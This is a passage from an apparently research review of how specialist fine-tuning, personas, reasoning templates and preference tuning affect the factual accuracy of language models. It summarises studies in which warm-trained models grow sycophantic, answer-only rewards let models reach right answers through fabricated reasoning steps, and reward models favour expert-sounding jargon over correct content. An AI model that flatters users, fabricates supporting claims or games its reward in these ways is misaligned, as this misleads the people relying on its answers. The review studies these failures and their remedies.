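Specialist training changes a model's wording, stored facts and weights together, so any of these could cause the loss of accuracy. Personas given in a prompt can help separate the causes because they change the style of the answers without changing the weights or supplying facts. If an expert persona still made the model less accurate, expert style would be a plausible cause of errors in specialist models. Experiments with prompted personas have had mixed results, and some of the harm came from personas unrelated to expertise.

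### Expert personas in the prompt

The clearest evidence of harm comes from *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. Zizhao Hu, Mohammad Rostami and Jesse Thomason of the University of Southern California tested six models with 12 personas. Eight were experts, such as a mathematician or a humanities scholar, and four were general characters, such as a safety monitor. On MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona. It fell to 68.0% with a persona of about five tokens, such as "You are a mathematician", and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. The researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, so the models did not have to write anything.

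Long personas raised some other scores. On open-ended tasks, a language model acting as judge gave higher marks to answers written with these personas in five of eight categories, including writing, science and extracting information from a text. It gave them lower marks in coding, mathematics and the humanities. With a long "safety monitor" persona, a model refused 70.9% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, up from 53.2%.

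Hu and colleagues explain this split by when in training a model acquires each ability. Facts come mostly from pre-training, while tone, layout and refusals come from instruction tuning. A persona strengthens the abilities from instruction tuning, which may interfere with recall. The explanation fits their finding that longer personas usually helped more with style and safety and hurt factual accuracy more. However, Hu and colleagues did not look inside the models for this interference.

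Their remedy is to train the persona into an adapter and switch it on only where it helps. The starting model answers each practice question with and without a persona, then compares the two answers twice, with the order swapped. The researchers keep the persona's answer only if it wins both times. They use these answers to train a LoRA adapter, with weights $\Delta\theta$, to reproduce the persona's style without the prompt. A small classifier, the gate, gives each new question $x$ a score $R(x)$ between 0 and 1, which decides whether the adapter is used:

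$$p(\cdot \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\theta+\Delta\theta}(\cdot \mid x) & \text{if } R(x) \ge 0.5 \\ p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In Qwen2.5 7B, the gate switched the adapter on for about 6% of MMLU questions and about three quarters of harmful requests. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, and the average refusal rate rose from 60.3% to 63.7%. The table gives MMLU accuracy for all five models that received an adapter:

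| Model | No persona | Matched persona in prompt | Average of all 12 personas in prompt | Adapter always on | Adapter with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% | 59.7% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% | 51.8% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% | 52.6% | 52.6% |

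The averages make the link between expert personas and the loss look stronger than it is. None of the 12 personas was a social scientist, so the "matched" persona for social science and miscellaneous questions was a helpful assistant. In the detailed results for Qwen2.5, the whole loss came from those questions. Accuracy with the science expert and the humanities scholar was the same as without a persona. However, Hu and colleagues also report a comparison in which personas lowered accuracy in every subject group.

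Llama's accuracy did fall with real expert personas, from 58.9% to 45.1% in science, from 65.1% to 50.6% in the humanities, and from 77.3% to 21.8% in social science. A model that had merely forgotten the social science answers would still score about 25% by guessing, so the persona must have disturbed how Llama chose among the answer letters.

In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton business school found no such collapse. They gave six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 198 graduate-level science questions and 300 questions in engineering, law and chemistry, asking each question 25 times per prompt. No expert persona reliably raised any model's accuracy on the science questions. On the other set, five of the six models gained nothing from expert personas, and nine comparisons showed significant losses. The exception, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved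 with all five expert personas, with the engineer persona raising its score by 8.9 points.

A persona can lower a model's score without affecting its knowledge. In these tests, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in about 11 of 25 attempts when given the persona of an expert in the wrong field, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. The baseline also had a persona, since its standing instructions described the model as "a very intelligent assistant".

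A larger study also found expert personas mostly harmless. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of persona, expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B did best with experts tailored to each question, such as "an expert in ancient history", which improved its performance on 37% of tasks and reduced it on none. Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22% of tasks when the persona's expertise was very narrow.

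Irrelevant details lowered accuracy more. Telling a model that its name was Gustavo or that its favourite colour was green could reduce accuracy by almost 30 points. That figure comes from the worst name or colour in each set, so it exaggerates the typical effect, but names and colours also caused significant losses on average. A loss after adding an expert persona therefore doesn't show that expertise caused it. A fair test would compare the persona with an equally long but irrelevant instruction.

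Personas may still be useful where style is part of what the user needs. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts on 1,140 open-ended questions and found that expert roles worked best for advice and in medicine and psychology. Prompts without a role produced better answers for explaining concepts in law, finance, science and technology.

### Warm and cold versions of the same answers

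Prompting experiments can't measure the effect of training a style into a model's weights. For expertise, the closest test is the always-on adapter, which lowered Qwen2.5's MMLU score by 4.3 points and barely changed those of Llama and Mistral. However, it mixed 12 personas, and there was no equivalent adapter trained on neutral answers to compare it with. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports modest falls on MMLU after persona training, but the best controlled evidence is about warmth rather than expertise.

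In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the replies in 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, making them sound like a close friend's but keeping every fact. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o itself, on the warm replies. They tested the models on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

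Warm training increased errors by 7.43 percentage points on average, ranging from 4.9 points in general knowledge to 8.6 in medicine. The increase reached 11.9 points when the user sounded sad and 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but controlling for length reduced the average increase only to 6.99 points. Scores on MMLU and a school mathematics test stayed about the same, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU, so broad benchmarks mostly did not detect the loss of accuracy.

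To check whether fine-tuning itself caused the loss of accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on a cold version of the same replies that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models did about as well as the starting models or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. They also made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of test conditions.

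The averages hide large differences between models. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives these changes in accuracy on plain questions, with no emotion or mistaken belief added:

| Model | After warm training | After cold training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.3 points | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | −4.1 points | Not tested in this version |
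| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.8 points | +7.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −9.7 points | −1.2 points |
| Mistral Small | −15.1 points | Not tested |

Mistral Small, which lost the most accuracy, had no cold-trained version for comparison. Cold training isn't a neutral comparison either, since Llama 70B gained 7.1 points from it. Practice at giving direct answers may improve accuracy by itself, which would widen the gap between warm and cold models. For Qwen2.5 32B, where cold training changed little, the gap is strong evidence that something in the warm replies reduced accuracy.

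Prompting models to be warm, without fine-tuning them, had less consistent effects. It raised Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions by 4.4 points and lowered Qwen2.5 32B's by 4.1.

The warmth study shows that rewriting answers for tone can make a model less accurate, but this finding applies only partly to expertise. Ibrahim and colleagues expected harm because warm language often goes with avoiding disagreement, and the harm was greater when users were sad or mistaken. Expert language doesn't have that association, and may even go with accurate statements in the text that models learn from. Expert style is closer in directness to the cold replies, which did little harm. But the cold rewrites didn't add technical terms, an expert's persona or unjustified certainty, so their results don't show that expert style is harmless.

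### The same conversations with no change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the root cause is distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the tests, rather than warmth. The training conversations often run over many turns, whereas most tests consist of single questions that require a short fact, a calculation or a choice. Training on them could make a model less suited to the tests, whatever the conversations' tone.

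To test this, they rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three models with 8 billion parameters. One copy of each model learned from ChatGPT's original replies and another from warm rewrites. The table shows changes from the starting model in percentage points, with the effect of the original replies first and that of the warm ones second:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
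|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| MedQA (medicine) | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −14 / +2 | +1 / −3 | −27 / −23 |
| MASK (honesty under pressure) | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

Across the first three tests, training on the original replies lowered scores by an average of 6.3 points, and training on the warm ones lowered them by 5.9. So fine-tuning can do this much damage without any change of tone. Shi and colleagues also tested reasoning, programming, safety and other abilities. In the 30 comparisons outside their empathy test, the model trained on original replies did worse than the warm one in 16, better in 11, and the same in three. Half of the 16 came from DeepSeek-R1, which normally reasons at length before it answers. Conversations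 without such reasoning may have been especially unsuitable for training it.

The results on TriviaQA are mixed. If $A$ stands for accuracy, the total effect of warm training splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{warm}} - A_{\text{start}} = (A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{start}}) + (A_{\text{warm}} - A_{\text{original}})$$

The total change has two parts, the effect of fine-tuning on the original conversations and the effect of rewriting the replies to be warm. For Llama, the total of −6 points consists of −2 from fine-tuning and −4 from rewriting. For Qwen3, the total of −9 consists of −5 from fine-tuning and −4 from rewriting. For DeepSeek-R1, the total of −5 consists of −14 from fine-tuning and +9 from rewriting, so fine-tuning on the warm replies did much less harm than fine-tuning on the original ones.

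The test had only 500 questions. If the models' errors were independent, a gap of 4 points would arise by chance about one time in five, while a gap of 9 points would be rare. The scoring could also have understated the warm models' accuracy, because TriviaQA answers had to match the reference exactly, and a correct answer can be marked wrong if it is a friendly paraphrase.

### Training data closer to the tests

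Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, which did much less damage. Warm training on the new data left TriviaQA scores unchanged in Llama and DeepSeek-R1 and lowered Qwen3's by 3 points. Warm training on the conversations had lowered scores by 5 to 9 points.

They take this as support for distribution shift, but the new dataset also differed in other ways. It was less than a third of the size, so training updated the weights fewer times, and GPT-4o wrote all the answers from scratch. Half of the examples came from the training sections of four of the benchmarks, which gave the models practice for those tests. Practice on the same benchmark can't explain the results on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which supplied no training examples. Those results could come from the closer match in format, the smaller amount of training or the better answers.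 The gains that Gudibande and colleagues got from training on short answers are similarly ambiguous.

The new data also provide some evidence against Shi and colleagues' main claim. They made a second set of answers to the same questions, varying the tone to suit each one: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. On the test of honesty under pressure, the models trained on uniformly warm answers scored lower than those trained on the varied ones, by 15 points in Llama, 29 in Qwen3 and 7 in DeepSeek-R1. Distribution shift can't easily explain these gaps, because the training questions were the same. On TruthfulQA and MedQA, however, the models trained on uniformly warm answers did as well or better.

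### What each control rules out

The two studies reach opposite conclusions partly because they trained and tested models differently:

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617, seen twice | 15,870, seen once |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 for open models | 0.00002 |
| Models | Five, from 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o | Three with 8 billion parameters |
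| Control | Cold rewrites, for three models | Original replies, for all models |
| Scoring of factual tests | Free answers, graded by GPT-4o | Multiple choice or exact match |

If each conversation counts as one training example, Shi and colleagues updated the weights about 500 times and Ibrahim and colleagues about 200 times. Shi and colleagues also used twice the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in both studies. It lost almost no accuracy on plain questions after Ibrahim and colleagues' lighter training for warmth. After the heavier training, it lost 6 points on TriviaQA and 9 on TruthfulQA. The comparison is rough because the studies scored answers differently, but it suggests that the amount of training matters.

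The cold control makes it unlikely that the conversations or training settings alone caused the losses in the three larger models. The cold and warm models were trained on rewrites of the same conversations, and the open models also used identical settings. GPT-4o needed a lower learning rate for cold training, so its result is less certain. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may have differed in more than warmth, so the control doesn't show that warmth itself caused the losses. The control also doesn't cover heavier training or smaller models.

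The control with no change of tone shows that a loss after warm training need not come from warmth, but tone could still have a separate effect. The original replies came from an older version of ChatGPT and have a style of their own. When GPT-4o rewrote them to be warmer, it may also have made them clearer, which could have hidden some harm from the tone. A better control would have GPT-4o rewrite every reply without changing its tone.

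The tests may also have missed some of the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues found losses when models wrote free answers but few on multiple-choice questions, and two of Shi and colleagues' three factual tests were multiple choice. On 10 of 11 tests, Llama's scores before fine-tuning match its scores when instructed to avoid emotional language. If its fine-tuned versions received the same instructions, any effect of tone may have been weaker than usual.

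The two sets of findings are compatible. Heavy fine-tuning on unsuitable conversations can make a small model less accurate whatever their tone, and a harmful tone can add to the loss or cause it when the training is lighter. If a specialist model becomes less accurate after training on expert answers, that is not by itself evidence that the expert style caused the loss.

### An experiment on expert style

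A decisive experiment would vary expert style while keeping the facts the same. Researchers could choose medical questions and sort the answers by whether the model knew them before fine-tuning. The same rewriting model would then put each answer in a plain style and an expert style. The plain version might be "This drug can harm the kidneys", and the expert version "This agent is potentially nephrotoxic". Specialists would check that both versions made the same claim with the same certainty, and the researchers would keep them similar in length.

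Four copies of the model would then receive the same amount of training, on plain or expert answers about known or unknown facts. In the simplest case, each possible cause predicts a different pattern of losses on new questions:

| Cause of the loss | Plain, known | Expert, known | Plain, unknown | Expert, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning itself | Loss | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Expert style | No loss | Loss | No loss | Loss |
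| Unknown facts | No loss | No loss | Loss | Loss |

The causes could also strengthen one another. An expert manner might do little harm when a model knows the facts but encourage it to guess when it doesn't. The following quantity measures this:

$$I = (A_{\text{plain, unknown}} - A_{\text{expert, unknown}}) - (A_{\text{plain, known}} - A_{\text{expert, known}})$$

Each $A$ is the accuracy of one of the four models on the same new questions. A positive $I$ means that expert style reduces accuracy more when the training facts are unknown. Interference between similar facts could lower the accuracy of both models trained on unknown facts, but it should affect plain and expert answers equally unless technical names make the facts harder to distinguish.

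Two more versions would help locate the cause. A fifth copy, trained on the starting model's own unedited answers, would show how much accuracy the model loses from fine-tuning on wording it already uses. A sixth, trained on expert answers that replace "may" with "is", would separate the effect of technical vocabulary from that of unjustified certainty. The researchers would need to repeat the training several times, on models of different sizes, and grade both free-form and short answers.

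Researchers would also need far more than 500 test questions to detect a difference of 2 points reliably. They would need about 9,000 if the models' errors were independent, or fewer if the models tended to miss the same questions.

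## How reasoning templates affect factual claims

A reasoning template usually adds many factual claims to an answer, whereas vocabulary and personas can change how the answer sounds without adding any. With a template, the model first writes out steps such as the possible diagnoses for a patient (a differential diagnosis) or the stages of a chemical reaction. The claims in these steps can be false even when the final answer is right.

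Developers train reasoning templates in two main ways. In distillation, a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning through supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning with an answer-only reward, the model makes several attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the attempts with correct answers more likely.

Neither method checks the facts along the way. The fine-tuning loss measures only how well the model predicts the teacher's words. An answer-only reward ignores everything before the answer. Suppose a question asks whether a patient with an eGFR of 25 should stop taking metformin. One attempt recommends stopping because the cut-off is 30, and another because the cut-off is 60. The second cut-off is wrong, but both attempts reach the right answer and earn the full reward. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought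 Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*, write the expected reward as

$$J_{\text{ans}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,T,\,A\sim\pi}\left[r_{\text{ans}}(A, y)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the question, $T$ the written reasoning, $A$ the model's answer and $y$ the correct one. The reward $r_{\text{ans}}$ doesn't depend on $T$, so two models that give the same answers equally often score the same, even if one of them writes many false steps in its reasoning.

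### Copied reasoning in medicine

Training a model to copy a teacher model's reasoning can improve its final answers while making its reasoning steps less accurate. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on solutions that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for medical exam questions. They tested the model on 1,273 new questions from MedQA. Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, judged each reasoning step separately, with instructions to ignore tone and confidence.

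| Measure | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one attempt | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| Accuracy, most common answer in 64 attempts | 74.7% | 84.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.096 | 0.034 |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6% | 50.3% |

The teacher's own steps had an error rate of 17.3%. The student's error rate rose most in steps that proposed or weighed diagnoses, from 31.1% to 61.8%. The student hedged about as often as before, so readers couldn't tell from its wording that it was making more errors.

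The error rate depends on the judge, but it rose by between 8 and 20 percentage points with every judge and prompt that Jiang and colleagues tried. A clinical expert who didn't know which model had written each step also found more errors after copying (40.7%, up from 27.4%). That check covered only 150 steps from three sources, so it is weak evidence by itself. Selecting examples with correct answers wouldn't solve the problem, because the error rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5% on questions that the model got right both before and after training.

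Accuracy could improve because choosing among four options requires much less than writing a true explanation. Training made the right option the model's most common answer on 159 questions, and on 123 of these it had already been the second most common. A small shift in probability was enough to change the result, but it didn't give the model the knowledge to support each step of its explanation.

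This looks like the guessing we would expect from behaviour cloning. A student trained to copy a weaker teacher, Qwen3 14B, had an error rate of 41.1%, perhaps because that teacher's reasoning contained fewer facts the student hadn't already learned. This explanation is untested because Jiang and colleagues didn't sort the teacher's claims by whether the student had already learned them.

The harm also depends on which model is trained and on the subject. Larger Qwen3 models were harmed less. At 32 billion parameters, the error rate rose from 22.8% to 30.6%. Mistral 7B started out much weaker, and training raised its accuracy from 48.6% to 67.6% and reduced its step errors from 56.5% to 49.1%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations, Qwen3 8B made no more step errors after training than before.

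### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Two 2025 studies compared reasoning models with ordinary ones and reached partly different conclusions. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, asked short factual questions from SimpleQA and TriviaQA and had a language model grade the answers. The table shows accuracy for some of their 12 model pairs.

| Training | Comparison model → reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
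|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4 32B Base → GLM-4-Z1 32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo 7B Base → MiMo 7B RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5 32B → DAPO-Qwen 32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
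| Copying only | Llama 3.1 8B → R1-Distill Llama 8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| Copying only | Llama 3.3 70B → R1-Distill Llama 70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models trained both to copy reasoning and with reinforcement learning improved on both tests. All three trained with reinforcement learning alone lost accuracy on TriviaQA, and all five trained only to copy reasoning lost accuracy on average across the two tests.

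The evidence for the benefits of the full pipeline is weaker than it looks. Yao and colleagues compared only one of the four models, GLM-4-Z1 32B, with its own pre-trained starting model. For Qwen3 32B, they compared the same model with its reasoning mode on and off, which measures the benefit of writing out steps, not the effect of training. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with the conversational version of DeepSeek-V3 because the pre-trained version was too expensive to run.

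Some of the losses also came from repetition rather than false claims. DeepMath-Zero, a model trained only with reinforcement learning, repeated the same flawed thought in 15–18% of its wrong responses. In one example, it repeated a line of television dialogue until it ran out of space and never answered.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found more hallucination in all six of their pairs. DeepSeek-R1, which had beaten DeepSeek-V3 in the other study, now did worse:

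| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 53.0% | 45.2% |
| HaluEval-QA (choosing the true answer from two) | 70.6% | 51.8% |
| HalluQA (questions in Chinese) | 59.1% | 51.1% |

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Four of Li and Ng's six reasoning models were only trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and both studies found that such training reduced factual accuracy. The studies conflict most clearly over DeepSeek-R1 itself, which could be because they used different tests. A model may recall more facts when it reasons at length and still be easier to mislead with a common misconception or a plausible false answer.

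Answer formatting problems may also have inflated the hallucination rates Li and Ng reported. A model that guesses on HaluEval-QA should be right half the time, but R1-Distill Qwen 7B scored 11.6%. It must have picked false answers more often than chance or often failed to give a usable answer.

Li and Ng blame rewards based only on the final answer, partly because training can get stuck on a wrong answer. If every attempt at a question gives the same wrong answer, every reward is zero and the model receives no signal to change. This explains why an error might remain after training, but not why a model would start to miss questions it used to answer correctly. It also doesn't apply to the models that only copied reasoning, because they received no rewards.

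Later reviews have not settled the question. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) describes studies in which reinforcement learning partly restored abilities that fine-tuning on reasoning had damaged. That could explain why models trained with both stages did better than those trained only to copy reasoning. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) examines 58 sources for a trade-off between reasoning and factual reliability. To count as evidence, a source had to show that one specified change, with everything else matched, improved reasoning and lowered factual reliability, each by more than a set margin. None did. Some compared complete systems that differed in data, rewards and training methods at once, and others had no separate measure of reasoning ability.

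The lack of such a result doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless. The medical experiment on copied reasoning comes fairly close to providing one, because it compared the same model before and after one kind of training. But it didn't include a second version of the model trained for equally long on plain answers, so some of the extra errors could have come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the copied reasoning.

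### Rewards that check each step

If training ignores the steps, an obvious remedy is to reward true steps directly. Li and Ng did this with questions that came with relevant Wikipedia passages. A program gave each sentence $z_j$ of the reasoning a score of 1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. The reward for a response $y$ with $N$ sentences was

$$R(y) = R_{\text{answer}}(y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{fact}}(z_j)$$

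where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with every sentence supported earns 2, and a right answer with every sentence contradicted earns 0. Li and Ng also reversed the training signal for individual sentences where necessary. If a response did better than the model's other attempts but contained a contradicted sentence, training made that sentence less likely and the rest of the response more likely.

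Training Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 of these questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems raised its score from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, and from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Training on the same data with only the answer reward gave lower scores on HaluEval-QA and a harder mathematics test, so checking the steps contributed to the improvement. The method needs reliable evidence for every training question, which may be hard to find in specialist fields.

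### How chemistry training reduced fabricated claims

Factual claims are easier to check in chemistry, because a program can compare many of them with a molecule's structure. Li and colleagues examined claims about functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that give molecules much of their behaviour. They counted a claim as fabricated if the group did not appear in the question, the model's answer or the reference answer, if there was one. In one case, a model named the correct molecule, which contains no nitrogen, even though its reasoning had referred to the molecule's nitrogen atoms.

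The study followed one model through four stages, with 16,107 responses at each stage. The tasks included describing molecules, designing them from descriptions and working out which ingredients would make them.

| Stage | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After SFT on worked chemistry reasoning | 22.1% |
| After answer-only reinforcement learning (Chem-R) | 22.6% |
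| After reinforcement learning that checked the claims | 4.3% |

In chemistry, specialist fine-tuning reduced fabrication by more than a third, the opposite of what happened in medicine. The two fields may differ because most of the chemistry questions supply a molecule or a description of one. Training can teach a model to work out a molecule's functional groups, whereas a claim about a disease usually has to come from stored knowledge. The starting model doesn't explain the difference, since Llama 3.1 8B made more step errors after copying medical reasoning (45.5%, up from 31.2%). The studies also counted errors differently, so their figures are not directly comparable.

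Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer left the fabrication rate almost unchanged, as its reward formula would suggest. When Chem-R designed molecules from descriptions, 41% of its answers were exactly right, but about 31% of those came with at least one fabricated claim. Fabrication was only slightly more common with wrong answers.

False claims in the reasoning did little harm to the answers because the model mostly didn't rely on them. Li and colleagues took 669 questions that Chem-R had answered correctly and replaced the names of functional groups with wrong ones. Replacing them in the reasoning made 5.1% of the answers wrong, while replacing them in the question made 41.3% wrong. Chem-R relied more on the pieces of the molecule that it often drafts in SMILES, a notation that represents structures as strings of letters and symbols. Among answers with such a draft,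 replacing it with a wrong structure made 11.4% wrong, more than twice the rate for changing group names in the reasoning.

Something similar may happen in medicine. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, a 2026 audit, interprets the long reasoning of HuatuoGPT-o1 8B as narration produced after the model has settled on its answer. But Jiang and colleagues tested their student model for this and found that copying had made it less committed to an answer before it began reasoning. In either case, readers may rely on a false step in the reasoning.

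The last stage of chemistry training made the reward for a right answer conditional on the absence of fabricated claims:

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + \mathbf{1}[\text{ER}=0]\;0.4\,r_{\text{answer}} + 0.4\left(1-\tfrac{H}{100}\right) + 0.2\,r_{\text{grounded}}$$

ER is the fabrication score for the reasoning, and the factor $\mathbf{1}[\text{ER}=0]$ is 1 if that score is zero and 0 otherwise. A single fabricated claim therefore costs the model its whole reward for the answer. $H$ is an overall hallucination score from 0 to 100, which also covers errors in the final answer. A model could avoid fabrication by making no claims, so the last term rewards it for naming up to five groups that are really there:

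$$r_{\text{grounded}} = 2\cdot\frac{\min(n_{\text{true}},5)}{5}\cdot\frac{n_{\text{true}}}{n_{\text{true}}+n_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{true}}$ and $n_{\text{false}}$ are the numbers of true and fabricated claims. Five true claims earn 2 points, and adding one false claim lowers the score to 1.67.

The model's performance on the chemistry tasks did not get worse. However, the drop to 4.3% comes from a single training run, and the program that measured it also supplied the training reward. That program recognises only certain kinds of claim, so it can miss errors about chemical mechanisms or errors that are worded unusually. The model also wrote its complete answer inside its reasoning more often than before (22% of responses, up from 14%). It may partly have learned to choose a molecule early and then describe it, which makes the claims easier to get right without improving the reasoning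 that led to the choice.

### Confidence after answer-only training

Answer-only rewards can also make a model more certain of its mistakes. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam. Its average internal certainty rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while its accuracy rose from 27.5% to only 42.5%. Even if the model was completely certain of every right answer, its average certainty in its wrong answers must have been at least 0.96.

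Li and Ng's theory predicts that a model must stay fairly random to find rewarded answers. Ma and colleagues found the opposite. Their explanation is that when only right answers are rewarded, a model gets the highest expected reward by putting all the probability on one right answer. This certainty can then carry over to questions the model gets wrong.

Standard calibration figures can hide this. Across five mathematics tests, expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.311 to 0.248 because the model was right more often. A version of ECE that counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeded accuracy worsened from 0.312 to 0.362. The exact values are doubtful, since under the published formulas this version can't be higher than the full ECE.

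There is less evidence on factual questions. Yao and colleagues measured a model's confidence by how often it repeated its most common answer. On TriviaQA, expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.042 higher in DeepMath-Zero than in its starting model. It was 0.026 lower than in the starting model for GLM-4-Z1 32B, which was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

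Ma and colleagues' remedy is to have the model state its confidence after each answer and to train the two parts separately. The answer earns a reward for being right. The stated confidence $c$ earns

$$R_c = -\left|\,c - \left(\lambda \bar{R} + (1-\lambda)R\right)\right|$$

where $R$ is 1 if this attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, $\bar{R}$ is the share of the model's attempts at the question that are right, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. If two of eight attempts are right and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the ideal confidence is 0.625 for a right attempt and 0.125 for a wrong one. Each reward changes only the probabilities of the words it applies to, so pressure to lower confidence doesn't interfere with learning to solve problems.

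With this method, average accuracy on the five tests was 60.8%, about the same as with answer-only training. The ECE of the model's stated confidence was 0.128, compared with 0.372 after answer-only training and 0.435 before any such training. A method that combined both goals in one reward calibrated the model almost as well but reached only 56.5% accuracy. These results are for mathematics. Ma and colleagues found similar results for programming but did not test recall of specialist facts.

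## How preference tuning rewards answers that sound expert

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not most of the advice that people want from a doctor or a lawyer. For such advice, developers usually use preference tuning, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model on the choices of human raters, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters or the reward model give too much weight to sounding expert, the language model learns to sound expert.

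### From a rater's choice to a trained habit

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If $W(Q,R)$ is the reward model's score for response $R$ to question $Q$, the predicted probability that a rater prefers $R_1$ to $R_2$ is

$$P(R_1 \succ R_2 \mid Q) = \sigma\bigl(W(Q,R_1) - W(Q,R_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. If one scores a point higher, its probability is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the raters' choices as well as possible, without using the raters' reasons for those choices.

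Suppose two answers rightly advise a patient to stop taking metformin, but only the plain one gives the correct cut-off. The technical one uses terms like "renal clearance" and gets the cut-off wrong. The reward model gives each answer 2 points for the advice, then adds 0.5 to the technical one for its jargon and deducts 0.3 for its error. The technical answer wins by 2.2 to 2.0, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers it is

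$$\sigma(2.2 - 2.0) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2}} \approx 0.55$$

Reinforcement learning can turn this slight preference into a strong habit. Developers normally penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the model that does best under this penalty:

$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\bigl(R(x,y)/\beta\bigr)$$

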